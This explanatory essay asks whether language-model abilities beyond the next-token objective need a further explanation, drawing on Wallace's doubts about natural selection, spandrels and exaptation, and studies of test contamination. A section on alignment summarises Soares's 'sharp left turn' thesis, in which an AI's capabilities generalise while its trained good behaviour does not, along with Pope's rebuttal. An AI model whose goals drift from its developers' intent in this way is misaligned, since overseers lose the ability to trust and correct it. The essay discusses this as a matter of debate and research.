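# Whether AI capabilities that exceed training objectives need a separate explanation

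## What does a training objective reward, and when does a capability exceed it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions fit that writing well. No part of this procedure specifically targets arithmetic, translation or chess, yet the resulting models can do all three. Researchers disagree about whether the training procedure accounts for these abilities or whether they need a further explanation. A similar dispute arose earlier in biology, where Alfred Russel Wallace doubted that natural selection could account for human mathematical ability. Making progress on the question for language models requires knowing exactly what their training rewards and what it neither rewards nor penalizes.

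### Next-token loss

Engineers call the pieces of text tokens; a token is usually a common word or a fragment of a rarer one. The training objective is the quantity that training pushes a model to improve. In the first and longest phase, pretraining, that quantity is the next-token loss, also known as cross-entropy: the average of minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. For a text of N tokens,

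$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the network, its parameters or weights. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a text begins "Paris is the capital of France", with one token per word. Given "Paris is the", a model assigns a probability of 0.25 to "capital", then 0.8 to "of" and 0.5 to "France". The losses on these tokens are 1.386, 0.223 and 0.693 nats, which average 0.768. A second model that differs only in giving "France" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105 on that token and an average of 0.572. The second model's better geography lowers its loss, even though the formula has no term for geography.

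Training lowers the loss by gradient descent. Each step calculates, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss on a batch of text, then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers it. Since every setting of the parameters is a possible model, one can describe training as selection among possible models. The description is imperfect because there is no population of competing models, and each step considers only small changes to the current one, so the final model can depend on the random starting values and the order of the text.

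The formula rewards prediction of the whole text, so training favors computation that helps many tokens later as well as computation that helps with the next token. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains how this happens. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, the computation at later positions draws on what the network computed at earlier ones. An error at the fiftieth token therefore sends a training signal back to the computation at the tenth, an effect known as pre-caching. The network also uses the same parameters at every position, so machinery that helps at one position also runs at others where it has no use. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing. When they trained small models on children's stories and blocked the signals from later tokens to earlier computations,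 the loss was 3.29 instead of 2.53.

### Test loss and the text that never occurs

A model could reach a low training loss by memorising. Researchers therefore also measure the test loss, the same average on text from the same source that the model did not train on. Write p for the distribution that produces the text and q for the model's own distribution. The expected test loss is then the sum of two parts (each divided by the number of tokens, if one wants an average per token). One is the entropy of p, the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

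$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is the extra loss from predicting with q when the text comes from p, and it is zero only if the two agree on everything p can produce. Minimising the test loss means minimising this divergence, so a model that does it perfectly reproduces p.

Each text x enters the sum with the weight p(x). A text that the source never produces has weight zero, so what the model does with it doesn't affect the sum. Inputs that the training data would never, or almost never, produce are called out-of-distribution inputs. Users supply them all the time, such as an odd puzzle, an invented language, or a prompt with fifty worked examples in a row. A perfect minimiser also predicts the mistakes in the text, at the rate at which the writers made them.

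### Reward

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) explains that after pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model on curated pairs of instructions and responses, then apply reinforcement learning with a reward signal derived from human preferences. Both steps change the same weights that pretraining set, and Lin warns against picturing them as a detachable filter on a neutral core.

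In reinforcement learning the model writes answers of its own, a scoring rule gives each answer a number, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective is the expected reward,

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

for a prompt x, an answer y and a reward r, averaged over the training prompts. If r is 1 when the last line of a solution matches the answer key and 0 otherwise, then every line of reasoning that ends in the right number earns the same. The rule has no entry for checking one's work or for starting again after a false step, though either may raise the reward by making right answers more frequent. Here there is no human text to reproduce, and so no penalty for departing from human mistakes.

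### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". They put "tried" in inverted commas because they do not assume that a model is an agent. They identify the model with its core function from tokens to scores, and count the prompt and the method of picking tokens from those scores as background conditions. A claim about capability must therefore state the conditions under which the model would succeed. It also needs a numerical threshold for "reliably". *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with checkable answers, counts a task as feasible when the probability of a correct solution stays above a fixed margin. If a model fails 128 times in a row, that probability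 is probably below about 3/128, or 2.3 per cent, but it may not be zero.

Dispositions affect success differently from capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses the word propensity for a systematic tendency in a model's behaviour, and models it with a differently shaped curve. More of a capability always raises the probability of success, but with a propensity such as risk aversion, success is likely only within a certain range, and too much or too little lowers the probability. One of the paper's examples is a system that is highly skilled at assigning staff to tasks but makes bad assignments because it is biased about age or gender.

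The distinction between ability and tendency matters because a training objective acts only on a model's output, which reflects both. A model may be able to compute a sum correctly and still rate a wrong answer as the more likely continuation, because careless writers produced the text. In that case, training has shaped how the model uses the ability without removing it. Elicitation means bringing out an ability that a model already has, rather than teaching it a new one.

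### Surplus capability and its grades

A surplus capability is an ability that a model has but that its training objective neither specifies nor obviously rewards. The idea partly overlaps with what the literature calls emergence. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) identifies three types of claim about emergence: sharp improvements as models or data grow, capabilities the model wasn't specifically trained for, and internal "world models" that arise from predicting tokens. Surplus capability is close to the second and does not depend on sharpness. Much of the debate over emergence is only about sharpness. For instance, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports the objection that sudden jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and disappear under smoother measures. Even if that objection is right, an ability that grew smoothly still needs an explanation.

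Next-token loss refers only to tokens, so almost everything a pretrained model can do exceeds the objective under this loose definition. For convenience, we can grade abilities by how they affect the loss, though this grading is not standard terminology.

A training objective rewards any capability that lowers the training loss or raises the reward, whether or not anyone intended it. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France is such a capability, as the three-token example showed.

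A loss-neutral capability is one that a model can have or lack with little or no change in its training and test loss. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) give a clear example in *Position*, a paper on what theories of generalisation leave out. They trained a transformer on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, then gave it openings in which an a came after a b, which never happens in such strings. In 43.7 per cent of cases, the model still completed the string with equal numbers of a's and b's. Two other models, which the researchers had pushed towards or away from this behaviour, reached the same minimal test loss but balanced the letters at very different rates.

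A loss-costly capability is one that a perfect minimiser of the training loss would not have. Suppose a model trains on account books whose clerks forget to carry in six out of ten sums that require it, always reaching the same wrong total. The perfect minimiser gives the wrong total a probability of 0.6 and the right one 0.4, so its preferred answer is wrong. A model that gives the right total 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1 adds better than the clerks, but its expected loss on every such token is higher by a KL divergence of 0.75 nats. The perfect minimiser must still compute the right total in some way to give it a probability of 0.4, and a prompt that resembles a careful clerk's work might bring it out. The loss rises when the model reliably adds correctly *in those account books*. The grade therefore applies to an ability under stated conditions, and an ability that the model doesn't use on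 ordinary text may not raise the loss.

### Too small to see is not unrewarded

People often place an ability in the loss-neutral grade because it seems too rare to matter. A made-up but realistic calculation shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that one token in a million in the training text is the answer to a multiplication. A model that cannot multiply spreads its guesses and pays 7 nats on such a token, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.0009 for the right answer. A model that can multiply pays 0.1 nats, a probability of about 0.9. The skill saves 6.9 nats per answer, and the average loss falls by

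$$\frac{7-0.1}{1{,}000{,}000}=0.0000069 \text{ nats,}$$

or 6.9 millionths of a nat.

Nobody would notice this on a loss curve. If the losses on single tokens scatter by about 2 nats, the average over a batch of four million tokens has a random error of about a thousandth of a nat, some 145 times the size of the effect. But ten trillion tokens of training text contain ten million multiplication answers, and over all of them the skill reduces the total loss by 69 million nats. A model used to compress that text would save about 12 megabytes by having the skill, while a program for long multiplication takes up perhaps a few hundred bytes. Training also rewards the skill in every batch, because each contains about four multiplication answers, and those tokens push the parameters towards multiplying however little they change the average loss.

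The model may still not learn to multiply. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained on a mixture of simple regression tasks. They proved that an optimal network of limited width keeps the features with the highest utility, defined as the frequency of a task times the amount of the task's signal that the feature explains. The network keeps a feature for a rare task only if its utility is higher than that of the least useful feature it would otherwise keep for the common tasks. If not, a small network fails to learn the rare task even with unlimited data.

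The same team then tested the idea on real language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They mixed two artificial tasks, a comparison and a modular addition, into ordinary pretraining text, at rates from roughly a thousand instances per batch down to one instance in every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks, and they could also solve instances they had not trained on. In the smaller models, updates from common text tended to undo what the model had learned from one rare example before the next appeared. The team presents this as one contributing cause among others, such as what a network of a given size can express, and did not test models of the largest scale. Still, the result is good evidence that a model can fail to learn a skill that training rewards. Training favours the skill, as the multiplication sum shows, but whether a given model acquires it depends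 on capacity and on competition from everything else in the text.

### Three things an explanation might explain

Suppose that a large model does learn to multiply. Training favoured the ability because multiplications occur in the data and getting them right lowers the total loss by 69 million nats. *Embers of autoregression*, by McCoy, Yao and colleagues, recommends looking at language models in general this way, starting from the problem they were trained to solve, which is predicting words in internet text.

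Another question is why training reached this solution among equally good ones. A memorised table of every product in the training text and a general procedure for multiplying would give the same answers on that text, but would differ on numbers that never occur in it. The loss on that text cannot explain why a model learned one and not the other. The explanation has to include an inductive bias, meaning whatever makes training produce one solution over others that fit the data equally well.

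Finally, one can ask how the ability works inside the model, such as which parts of the network hold the digits and which combine them. Rofin and colleagues point out that most research on model internals takes this "teleological" view. It describes a feature by its role in the finished algorithm and explains less about the training signals that made the feature develop. Even a complete description of how a model multiplies would not explain why training produced that mechanism.

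The answers to these questions depend on the grade of ability. For a rewarded ability, the objective explains why training favoured it, though it may not settle whether the model learns a table or a procedure. For a loss-neutral ability, the objective gives no such reason, so the explanation has to show why training produced this solution rather than another with the same loss. The objective penalises a loss-costly ability, so explaining it requires an appeal to imperfect minimisation or to a later phase of training with a different objective. Some of the disagreement in the literature arises because people use the word "explanation" for answers to different questions.

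*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) assumes that LLMs' abilities need an explanation, including any that the models were not directly trained for. The candidate explanations differ in substance.

- The objective suffices, at least for long-range coherence: Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove that optimising next-token prediction in a recurrent network yields continuations that no algorithm of bounded description length can tell from real text.
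- Ordinary learning theory can be extended to do the job, a programme that Li, Jiang and colleagues, in *On the Generalization Ability of Next-Token-Prediction Pretraining*, pursue with bounds that depend on the number of training sequences, their length and the size of the model.
- Low test loss leaves too much open, so that abilities such as in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights) need a separate theory of inductive bias; this is the view of Reizinger and colleagues.
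- The make-up of the data decides a great deal, since for Huang and colleagues the frequency and complexity of a task govern which models learn it.
- Some features are by-products, arriving with machinery that training selected for its use elsewhere in the text, as circuit sharing allows.
- Accident plays a part: *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities appear abruptly, at moments that vary with the random starting values.
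- Part of the supposed surplus is not surplus, because developers increasingly use knowledge of the test tasks when they train, which according to Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distorts claims about emergent capabilities.

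## What does evolutionary biology teach about abilities that selection did not aim at?

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, argued in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870) that it could not account for the human mind. He thought people have abilities that could not have helped their ancestors survive or reproduce. Some people suspect, for similar reasons, that predicting the next token cannot account for everything language models do. Biologists and philosophers have had a century and a half to look for the fault in this reasoning.

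### Wallace's argument

Without its examples, the argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection produces a trait only if the trait helps its possessor at the time, and develops it only as far as that use requires.
2. Prehistoric people had brains nearly as large as those of modern Europeans, and so had the capacity for higher mathematics and abstract thought.
3. They had no use for such thought, since their way of life demanded little more intelligence than an animal's.
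4. Therefore natural selection alone did not produce the human brain.

Wallace's evidence for the second premise came from skulls. He set the average brain size of the great apes at 10, and on that scale put the average at 26 for the living peoples he called savages, whom he used as stand-ins for prehistoric humans, and at 32 for Europeans. He thought the gap in attainment was far wider, and that a ratio of a thousand to one would probably understate the difference between a good mathematician and someone who could count only to three or five. Since their brains might differ in size by no more than six to five, he concluded that the smaller brain had to contain a "surplusage of power".

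His ranking of peoples was common at the time, and it is wrong. He believed, for instance, that the languages of these peoples had no words for abstract ideas, which linguists have since found to be false. The puzzle does not depend on the ranking, because people with modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone wrote down an equation.

Wallace distinguished traits that were useless when they appeared from traits that were harmful. His main example of a useless trait was the capacity for mathematics. His example of a harmful one was the loss of body hair, since people all over the world cover their backs against rain and cold and so evidently miss the hair. Useless and harmful traits correspond to loss-neutral and loss-costly capabilities in language models.

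To Wallace, traits that were useless at first and indispensable later also looked like the work of a mind that had prepared for the future, as a breeder does. He compared them to the London dray-horse, which natural selection alone would perhaps never have produced, though a naturalist who knew nothing of breeders might insist that it had. The rest of his argument does not depend on this inference to a guiding intelligence. Wallace admitted that he might be wrong about it, but maintained that if he was, some deeper law must still underlie natural selection.

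### The replies

The first premise uses "trait" for both an organ and each thing the organ can do. The American philosopher Chauncey Wright relied on this distinction in his 1870 review *Limits of Natural Selection*. Even if selection enlarged the brain only because a larger brain was useful, it doesn't follow that everything a larger brain can do was useful. Abilities beyond people's needs might be "only incidental" to powers that served them directly. Many animals feed or breathe by suction, and engineers later used the same physical principle in the pump, but nobody concludes that these animals have a faculty they don't need or that suction evolved in anticipation of pumps. Wright found another example in Wallace's own writings, which describe birds with little natural song that learn much better songs from other species when caged.

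Wright also denied the third premise. He argued that early humans used language, and that even the smallest proficiency in it might take more brain power than the greatest proficiency in anything else an animal does. Using a sign requires turning attention from the thing it suggests back to the sign itself, which reverses the ordinary direction of association. Abstract reasoning takes this ability further. Wright could therefore explain the gap between a mathematician and someone who can count only to five without supposing a large difference in their brains. The mathematician uses the same faculties more persistently and has learned methods that a civilization developed.

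In his reply, he conceded that natural selection cannot account for the relation between the ability to use words and the ability to do geometry, any more than it can for the relation between suction and pumps. It presupposes such relations. A by-product explanation therefore has two parts: selection favoured one ability, and some fact about minds or about the world makes the other ability come with it. That fact is an addition to the theory of selection, although it is nothing like a breeder.

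Darwin rejected the conclusion, and his letters suggest that he had already relaxed the first premise. On 27 March 1869, while waiting for the 1869 article in which Wallace first aired his doubts, Darwin wrote to Wallace that he hoped it had not "murdered too completely your own & my child". He added that he had lately been attributing much more to "mere useless variability", which is hard to reconcile with the rule that every trait must have a use. After reading the article, he wrote to Wallace on 14 April that he differed "grievously" and saw no need for an additional cause in the case of man, but that the subject was too long for a letter. He answered publicly in *The Descent of Man* (1871). According to Downes's *Evolution of Mind*, Darwin there extended selection to the mind in the same way as to eyes and hands, and gave evolutionary accounts of language, the moral sense and belief in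 gods.

A century later, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked the first premise in general, in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). A spandrel is the tapering, roughly triangular space left over where rounded arches meet under a dome. Anyone who sets a dome on rounded arches gets spandrels, whether or not anyone wants to decorate them. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the building around them. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists too often split an organism into traits and invented a use for each. In a later essay on Wallace, Gould observed that a factory may install a computer only to issue pay cheques, but the computer can still play noughts and crosses.

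Gould and Elisabeth Vrba's *Exaptation* (1982) distinguishes adaptations, which selection built for their present role, from exaptations, which are useful now but which selection did not build for that role. Some exaptations had an earlier use, as feathers may have kept animals warm before any of them flew, and others began as by-products with no use at all. A feature's present usefulness therefore does not show what selection favoured in the past, and selection may have helped produce a feature that had no past use. Mathematics is an exaptation if it now helps people to survive and reproduce, and only a by-product if it doesn't.

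In *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), Steven Pinker mainly denied the third premise. He argued that human ancestors lived by reasoning. They overcame the defences of plants and animals with traps, weapons, coordinated hunts and ways of removing poisons, and they traded what they knew through language. That way of life favours intuitive theories of objects, forces, places and other people's beliefs. Pinker did not claim that it favours algebra. To explain abilities of that kind, he added a second hypothesis, that people can take concepts developed for physical and social problems, apply them by metaphor to abstract subjects, and combine them. His account therefore also includes a by-product, but a much smaller one than in an account where hunters needed hardly any intelligence.

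These replies are compatible and differ only on proportion. The surplus looks larger if one thinks the original task was less demanding. Wright pointed out that nobody had any measure of the brain power that simple language requires, and without one we cannot compare needs with abilities. The same problem applies to language models as long as nobody knows how much ability good prediction requires.

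### From natural selection to gradient descent

The comparison between the two processes has some mathematical support. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, describe a simple learner that has several possible responses, each with a weight. It picks a response at random in proportion to the weights, and adds to the weight of that response according to how well it did. Write p<sub>i</sub> for the probability of response i, r<sub>i</sub> for its average payoff and W for the sum of the weights. When W is large, the expected change in p<sub>i</sub> per trial is approximately

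$$\Delta p_i \approx \frac{1}{W}\,p_i\,(r_i-\bar r), \qquad \bar r=\sum_j p_j r_j$$

A response that does better than average becomes more probable. If p<sub>i</sub> is the share of a population with a given trait and r<sub>i</sub> is the fitness of that trait, this is the standard equation for natural selection without mutation, up to the factor 1/W. If two responses have weights of 50 each and payoffs of 0.8 and 0.2, the average payoff is 0.5, so the probability of the better response rises by about 0.5 × 0.3 / 100, or 0.0015, on each trial.

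The equation fits reinforcement learning, where the model tries responses and receives rewards, better than it fits pretraining, where the text supplies the next token and a single update raises that token's probability and lowers the rest. The equation also does not cover by-products, because it describes only competition among existing responses, not which other abilities come with the winning response.

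The third premise of Wallace's argument is the weakest when applied to language models. Early humans did not encounter algebra, but a language model's training text is full of it, in textbooks, forum answers and marked homework, and every correct prediction of a worked solution lowers the loss. The ability to do the kind of mathematics that people write down has therefore been useful since the start of training, and it exceeds the objective only in the sense that the objective's wording doesn't mention it.

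The first premise also changes. Natural selection works through the number of an organism's surviving offspring, a single result to which all its traits contribute, and chance swamps small advantages. A common rule in population genetics is that selection has little effect on an advantage smaller than about 1/(2N), where N is the effective size of the population. With N at 10,000, a figure geneticists often use for human ancestors, an ability that raised the expected number of surviving children by less than one part in 20,000 would spread or vanish mostly by luck. The next-token loss, by contrast, scores every token separately, so training strengthens a rarely useful skill each time it would have helped. Huang and colleagues found that updates from common text can still undo this strengthening in a small model, so the two processes differ in degree.

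Training also favors any further reduction in the loss, even if the model already outperforms its rivals. But by-products should survive more easily in networks than in animals, because unused machinery burdens a network less. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so selection works against brain tissue that does nothing. An unused circuit doesn't add to the next-token loss, though some training methods add a small penalty for large weights, and the circuit may take up capacity that other tasks could use.

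Neither natural selection nor pretraining can prepare for needs that have not yet arisen, so this part of the first premise holds for both. The pre-caching that Rofin and colleagues described is consistent with this, because the later tokens it prepares for are already in the training text. Pretraining cannot prepare a model in this way for a puzzle that a user will invent the following year.

The largest difference is that a researcher can train a small language model twice from the same random starting values and change one factor, while nobody can rerun human evolution without hunting or without language. If the model still learns to multiply after the researcher removes all worked multiplications from the text, the ability came as a by-product of something else. The researcher can also leave the multiplications in and exclude only their answers from the loss, which tests whether the model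 needs direct reward for the answers or learns enough from having them in the text. Repeating the run with new starting values shows how much of the result was due to chance. Biologists can do something similar with bacteria, but for the human brain they must rely on evidence from fossils, living relatives and genes.

The breeder, too, has a counterpart in AI development. After pretraining, developers select for particular purposes through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and they keep records of it. Someone who knew only about pretraining might correctly infer this second selection from a chatbot that answers politely and declines some requests. Appealing to a second selector was speculative in the case of the human mind, but for a deployed model, someone with access to the training records can check the claim.

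### Human evolution in arguments about alignment

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, use human evolution to predict how AI will develop. In *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that capabilities generalise further than alignment. Evolution selected human ancestors only for passing on their genes, yet humans became able to do physics and engineering, far outside anything their ancestors had met. They did not adopt passing on their genes as a goal once they could understand the idea, and they invented contraception. Soares expects a similar break in AI, which he calls the sharp left turn, when a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but the good behaviour it learned in training does not.

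Quintin Pope replied in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) that the jump in human abilities had a special cause. Evolution shaped the genes that set up the brain, but people acquired their knowledge by learning during their own lifetimes, and for most of the past nearly all of it died with them. Once people could pass on a good deal of it through language and imitation, knowledge accumulated over generations, and human abilities rose very quickly by evolutionary standards. Training a language model has no comparable loss of knowledge to overcome, because gradient descent directly changes the weights that hold what the model knows, and the training text already contains the accumulated culture.

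Pope's explanation of the jump in human abilities is close to Wright's 1870 view that the philosopher differs from the early human mainly by an inheritance from outside. It is a strong objection to using human history as evidence for a *sudden* rise in AI capabilities. It is a weaker objection to the other half of Soares's claim, that abilities may carry over to new situations where goals do not, because that half does not depend on how fast the abilities arrived. But evolution provides only one case as evidence for that half, and its selection process differs from gradient descent in the ways described above.

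The two writers differ less about surplus capability than they seem to. Both assume that selection for reproduction, together with learning and culture, was enough to produce people who could reach the Moon. They disagree about what such a process does to goals and how quickly abilities grow.

### "Just a next-token predictor"

Philosophers have argued over a related slogan, that a large language model is *just* a next-token predictor. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber reject it with two arguments. They begin by asking why a hard-nosed description should stop at tokens, when one could call the model just a number cruncher, since everything it does is arithmetic on arrays. Hardly anyone says this, because developers optimised the arithmetic for predicting tokens, and that history makes the model a token predictor.

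Grzankowski, Downes and Forber's first argument applies the same reasoning to things people design. On an influential view, a thing's function is what someone designed it to do, and functions can change. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children played with it, the manufacturer sold it as a toy and improved it for play by adding colours and moulds, so its function changed. WD-40's makers developed it to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it to loosen and lubricate, but the company has largely left the basic product as it was, so they argue that it remains a water displacer that happens to lubricate well. Language models resemble Play-Doh, because after pretraining their developers optimise them for answering questions and giving advice.

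This is a fair account of function, or what a model is for, but function is a poor guide to ability. WD-40, the argument's own example, does lubricate. By the same argument, a pretrained model that has not been fine-tuned would be just a next-token predictor, even if it could translate from French to English without a mistake. In Gould and Vrba's terms, fine-tuning can turn a by-product of pretraining into something that training has selected, but the ability existed before it was selected.

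The second argument, about explanation, starts from the gene's-eye view of evolution, which George Williams proposed and Richard Dawkins made famous. On this view, selection acts only on genes. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber hold that this leaves out too much. Genes have to work together in a genome, and a "selfish" gene that spreads by copying itself can damage the genome that carries it. A biologist who looks only at competition between genes misses this conflict between gene and genome. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, the things copied, from interactors, the things that live or die in the world. In the same way, they argue, next-token prediction describes how a model assembles a paragraph but not how the paragraph is organised. A model trained on baseball and a model trained on baking both predict tokens, so token prediction alone cannot explain why only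 the second can tell you how to whisk an egg.

The example refutes the bare slogan, but it does not show that an explanation needs anything beyond the objective and the data. The obvious explanation of the difference is that the two models minimised the same loss on different text. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber also cite the attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on many earlier tokens, as a sign that it does more than mere next-token prediction. But the standard objective is already to predict each token from *all* the earlier ones in view, so one would expect it to reward a network of associations among distant words. Their argument establishes that a good explanation has to describe the structure that training produced, but it leaves open whether anything besides the objective and the data selected that structure.

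Murray Shanahan, the philosopher and computer scientist they chose as their main target, holds a milder view. He had written that many tasks that demand intelligence in humans "can be reduced to next-token prediction", and that such prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems a model has not seen before. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, a short clarification, Shanahan (2024) says that he never meant to endorse reductionism and would now write "cast as" instead of "reduced to". Following the later Wittgenstein, he is interested in when it is appropriate to use a word such as "belief".

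For Shanahan, how well the word "belief" fits depends on the system. The bare-bones model is the trained network alone, which does nothing until someone builds it into something larger. A chatbot adds a loop that picks tokens and takes turns with a user. Other systems can also take in images, run code or control a robot. A simple chatbot asked whether a particular pot is full of water cannot go and look, and Shanahan holds that the word "belief" has its original use in that kind of checking. The more that is added to the model, the fewer caveats the word needs. These caveats are not evidence against the bare-bones model's abilities, and his original remark about reasoning problems presupposes that prediction can produce abilities beyond the examples in the text.

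### Arguments from training history

The slogan about next tokens is usually a premise for a stronger claim, that a model cannot really reason, understand or believe. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) calls such reasoning etiological debunking, because it uses a behaviour's causal history to undercut what the behaviour seems to show. The paper distinguishes two forms. A superfluity argument holds that the training history already explains the behaviour, so we need not suppose that the model has the capacity. An exclusion argument holds that the capacity requires a certain kind of history, which the model lacks, so the capacity cannot explain the behaviour. Either argument can also start from how the model works now, for instance that it multiplies matrices.

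A superfluity argument succeeds only if the two explanations compete and the debunking one is better. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues think that the explanations often don't compete. Predicting the token after "2 + 2 =" is doing arithmetic, and completing a syllogism is doing logic. Training on next-token prediction includes such tasks, so it may be how the model learned to reason. In some cases the explanations do compete. A model trained on people's descriptions of their experiences would produce similar descriptions whether or not it had any experiences, so its descriptions are poor evidence that it has any.

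On the second condition, the debunking explanation is usually simpler but far less informative. In one test of whether a model can follow another person's false belief, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves the marble, and the model must say where Sally will look. If the model has a general grasp of what others believe, it should also succeed on quite different stories. If it matches surface patterns, small changes to the story should make it fail. The debunking explanation, that developers trained the model to predict tokens, is consistent with both results, so it gives no reason to expect one over the other.

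That criticism applies more to the slogan than to training histories in general. Training history explains little when people reduce it to the name of the objective, but they can make predictions from a detailed one. Someone who knows how often a task occurs in the text and how large the model is can partly predict whether the model will have learned it, as the experiments of Huang and colleagues showed.

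Exclusion arguments, which deny that models have a capacity because they lack something it requires, face a different difficulty. Emily Bender and colleagues, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), argued that a language model writes without representing what its reader is thinking, since its training data gave it no practice in communicating with anyone. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues answer that a model might well learn to represent people's intentions because doing so helps it to predict what they write, or because later training rewards answers that people prefer. Evidence is needed to settle whether a model has done so. When a model certainly lacks something, such as a body, the argument also needs the premise that the capacity depends on it, and that premise is disputed for consciousness. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues conclude that we may sometimes ascribe undemanding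 states such as beliefs to language models, but should be far more cautious about ascribing consciousness.

The case against exclusion is stronger for capabilities than for minds. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed under stated conditions if it tried. This definition doesn't depend on the model's past, so two models with identical weights would have the same capabilities even if one came from training and the other from a very unlikely random draw. A model's history can count only as evidence about what its weights do.

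The quality of the evidence depends on how much of the training history is known. A complete record, including every text and random number, determines the weights and therefore every ability, but nobody can work out the abilities from it without in effect building the model and testing it. The objective alone leaves many abilities undetermined, as Reizinger and colleagues showed with their letter-balancing transformers. Developers usually have something between the two, which is most useful for identifying test results to distrust. If the questions in an exam also appeared in the training text, a perfect score may reflect memory alone, and the model has to be tested on new questions before anyone can credit it with the skill.

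## How is surplus capability measured, and how much of it is real?

Most evidence about what language models can do comes from test scores, and researchers have documented two good reasons to doubt them. A model may have seen the test questions in training, and a harsh scoring rule can make steady progress look like a sudden new ability. Together, these effects shrink the surplus that needs explaining, on some tests a great deal, but they don't remove it.

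### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test material in the training text. Test questions circulate on web pages, in code repositories and in forum posts, so a developer who collects text from the web will usually collect some of them too. Suppose a model has memorised a share c of the answers to a test, and has enough skill to get a share a of the remaining questions right. Its score is

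$$s = c + (1-c)\,a$$

If a is 0.5 and c is 0.2, the score is 0.6. If the same model scores 0.5 on new questions of equal difficulty, the formula returns the 0.2 that came from memory.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) compared models' accuracy on a popular public set of word problems with their accuracy on more than a thousand new problems commissioned to match it. Accuracy fell by up to 8 per cent on the new problems, and several families of models did consistently worse on them. The strongest models lost very little, and all the models could solve problems that they cannot have seen. Contamination therefore inflated the models' measured ability in school arithmetic but did not account for all of it.

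Matched tests are expensive to write. Oren and colleagues (2024), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, found a way to detect contamination with the old questions. It relies on the fact that the order of questions in a published file is often arbitrary. A model that never trained on the file has no reason to find that order more probable than any other, whereas a model that did may have picked up which question follows which. The tester computes the probability that the model gives to the whole file in its published order, then does the same for m random shuffles. If k of the shuffles score at least as high as the published order, the p-value is

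$$\frac{1+k}{1+m}$$

A model that had not trained on a test set would assign its published order a higher probability than all 99 random shuffles of its examples only one time in a hundred. Oren and colleagues could detect test sets of a thousand examples in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, even when the set had appeared only a few times in its training text.

A positive result is strong evidence, but a negative one is weak because the method misses questions that appeared in the training text individually, in a different order, or reworded. The method also requires the model's probabilities, which many companies do not release.

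Partial overlap is harder to judge. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) reports that models do better on programming problems when similar solutions occur in their training text. Some of that advantage may be copying, but a good learner should also benefit from similar examples. Comparing problems published before and after a model's training data ends can help. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) makes this comparison and finds that success depended on a problem's release date and how often it appeared on GitHub.

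Developers can also raise a score without using any test questions, by training on similar material. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied this practice and propose giving every model the same training on the task before comparing them. When they did so, instances of supposedly emergent behaviour gradually disappeared, so part of the apparent effect of model size had come from training on the task.

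### Sudden abilities and the scoring rule

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. One example is arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero at sizes below 13 billion parameters, and scores rose sharply at that size.

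Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the sharpness often comes from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with independent probability p. Under exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every token is correct, the model's expected score is p to the tenth power.

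| Probability of getting a token right | Loss per answer token, in nats | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 90% |

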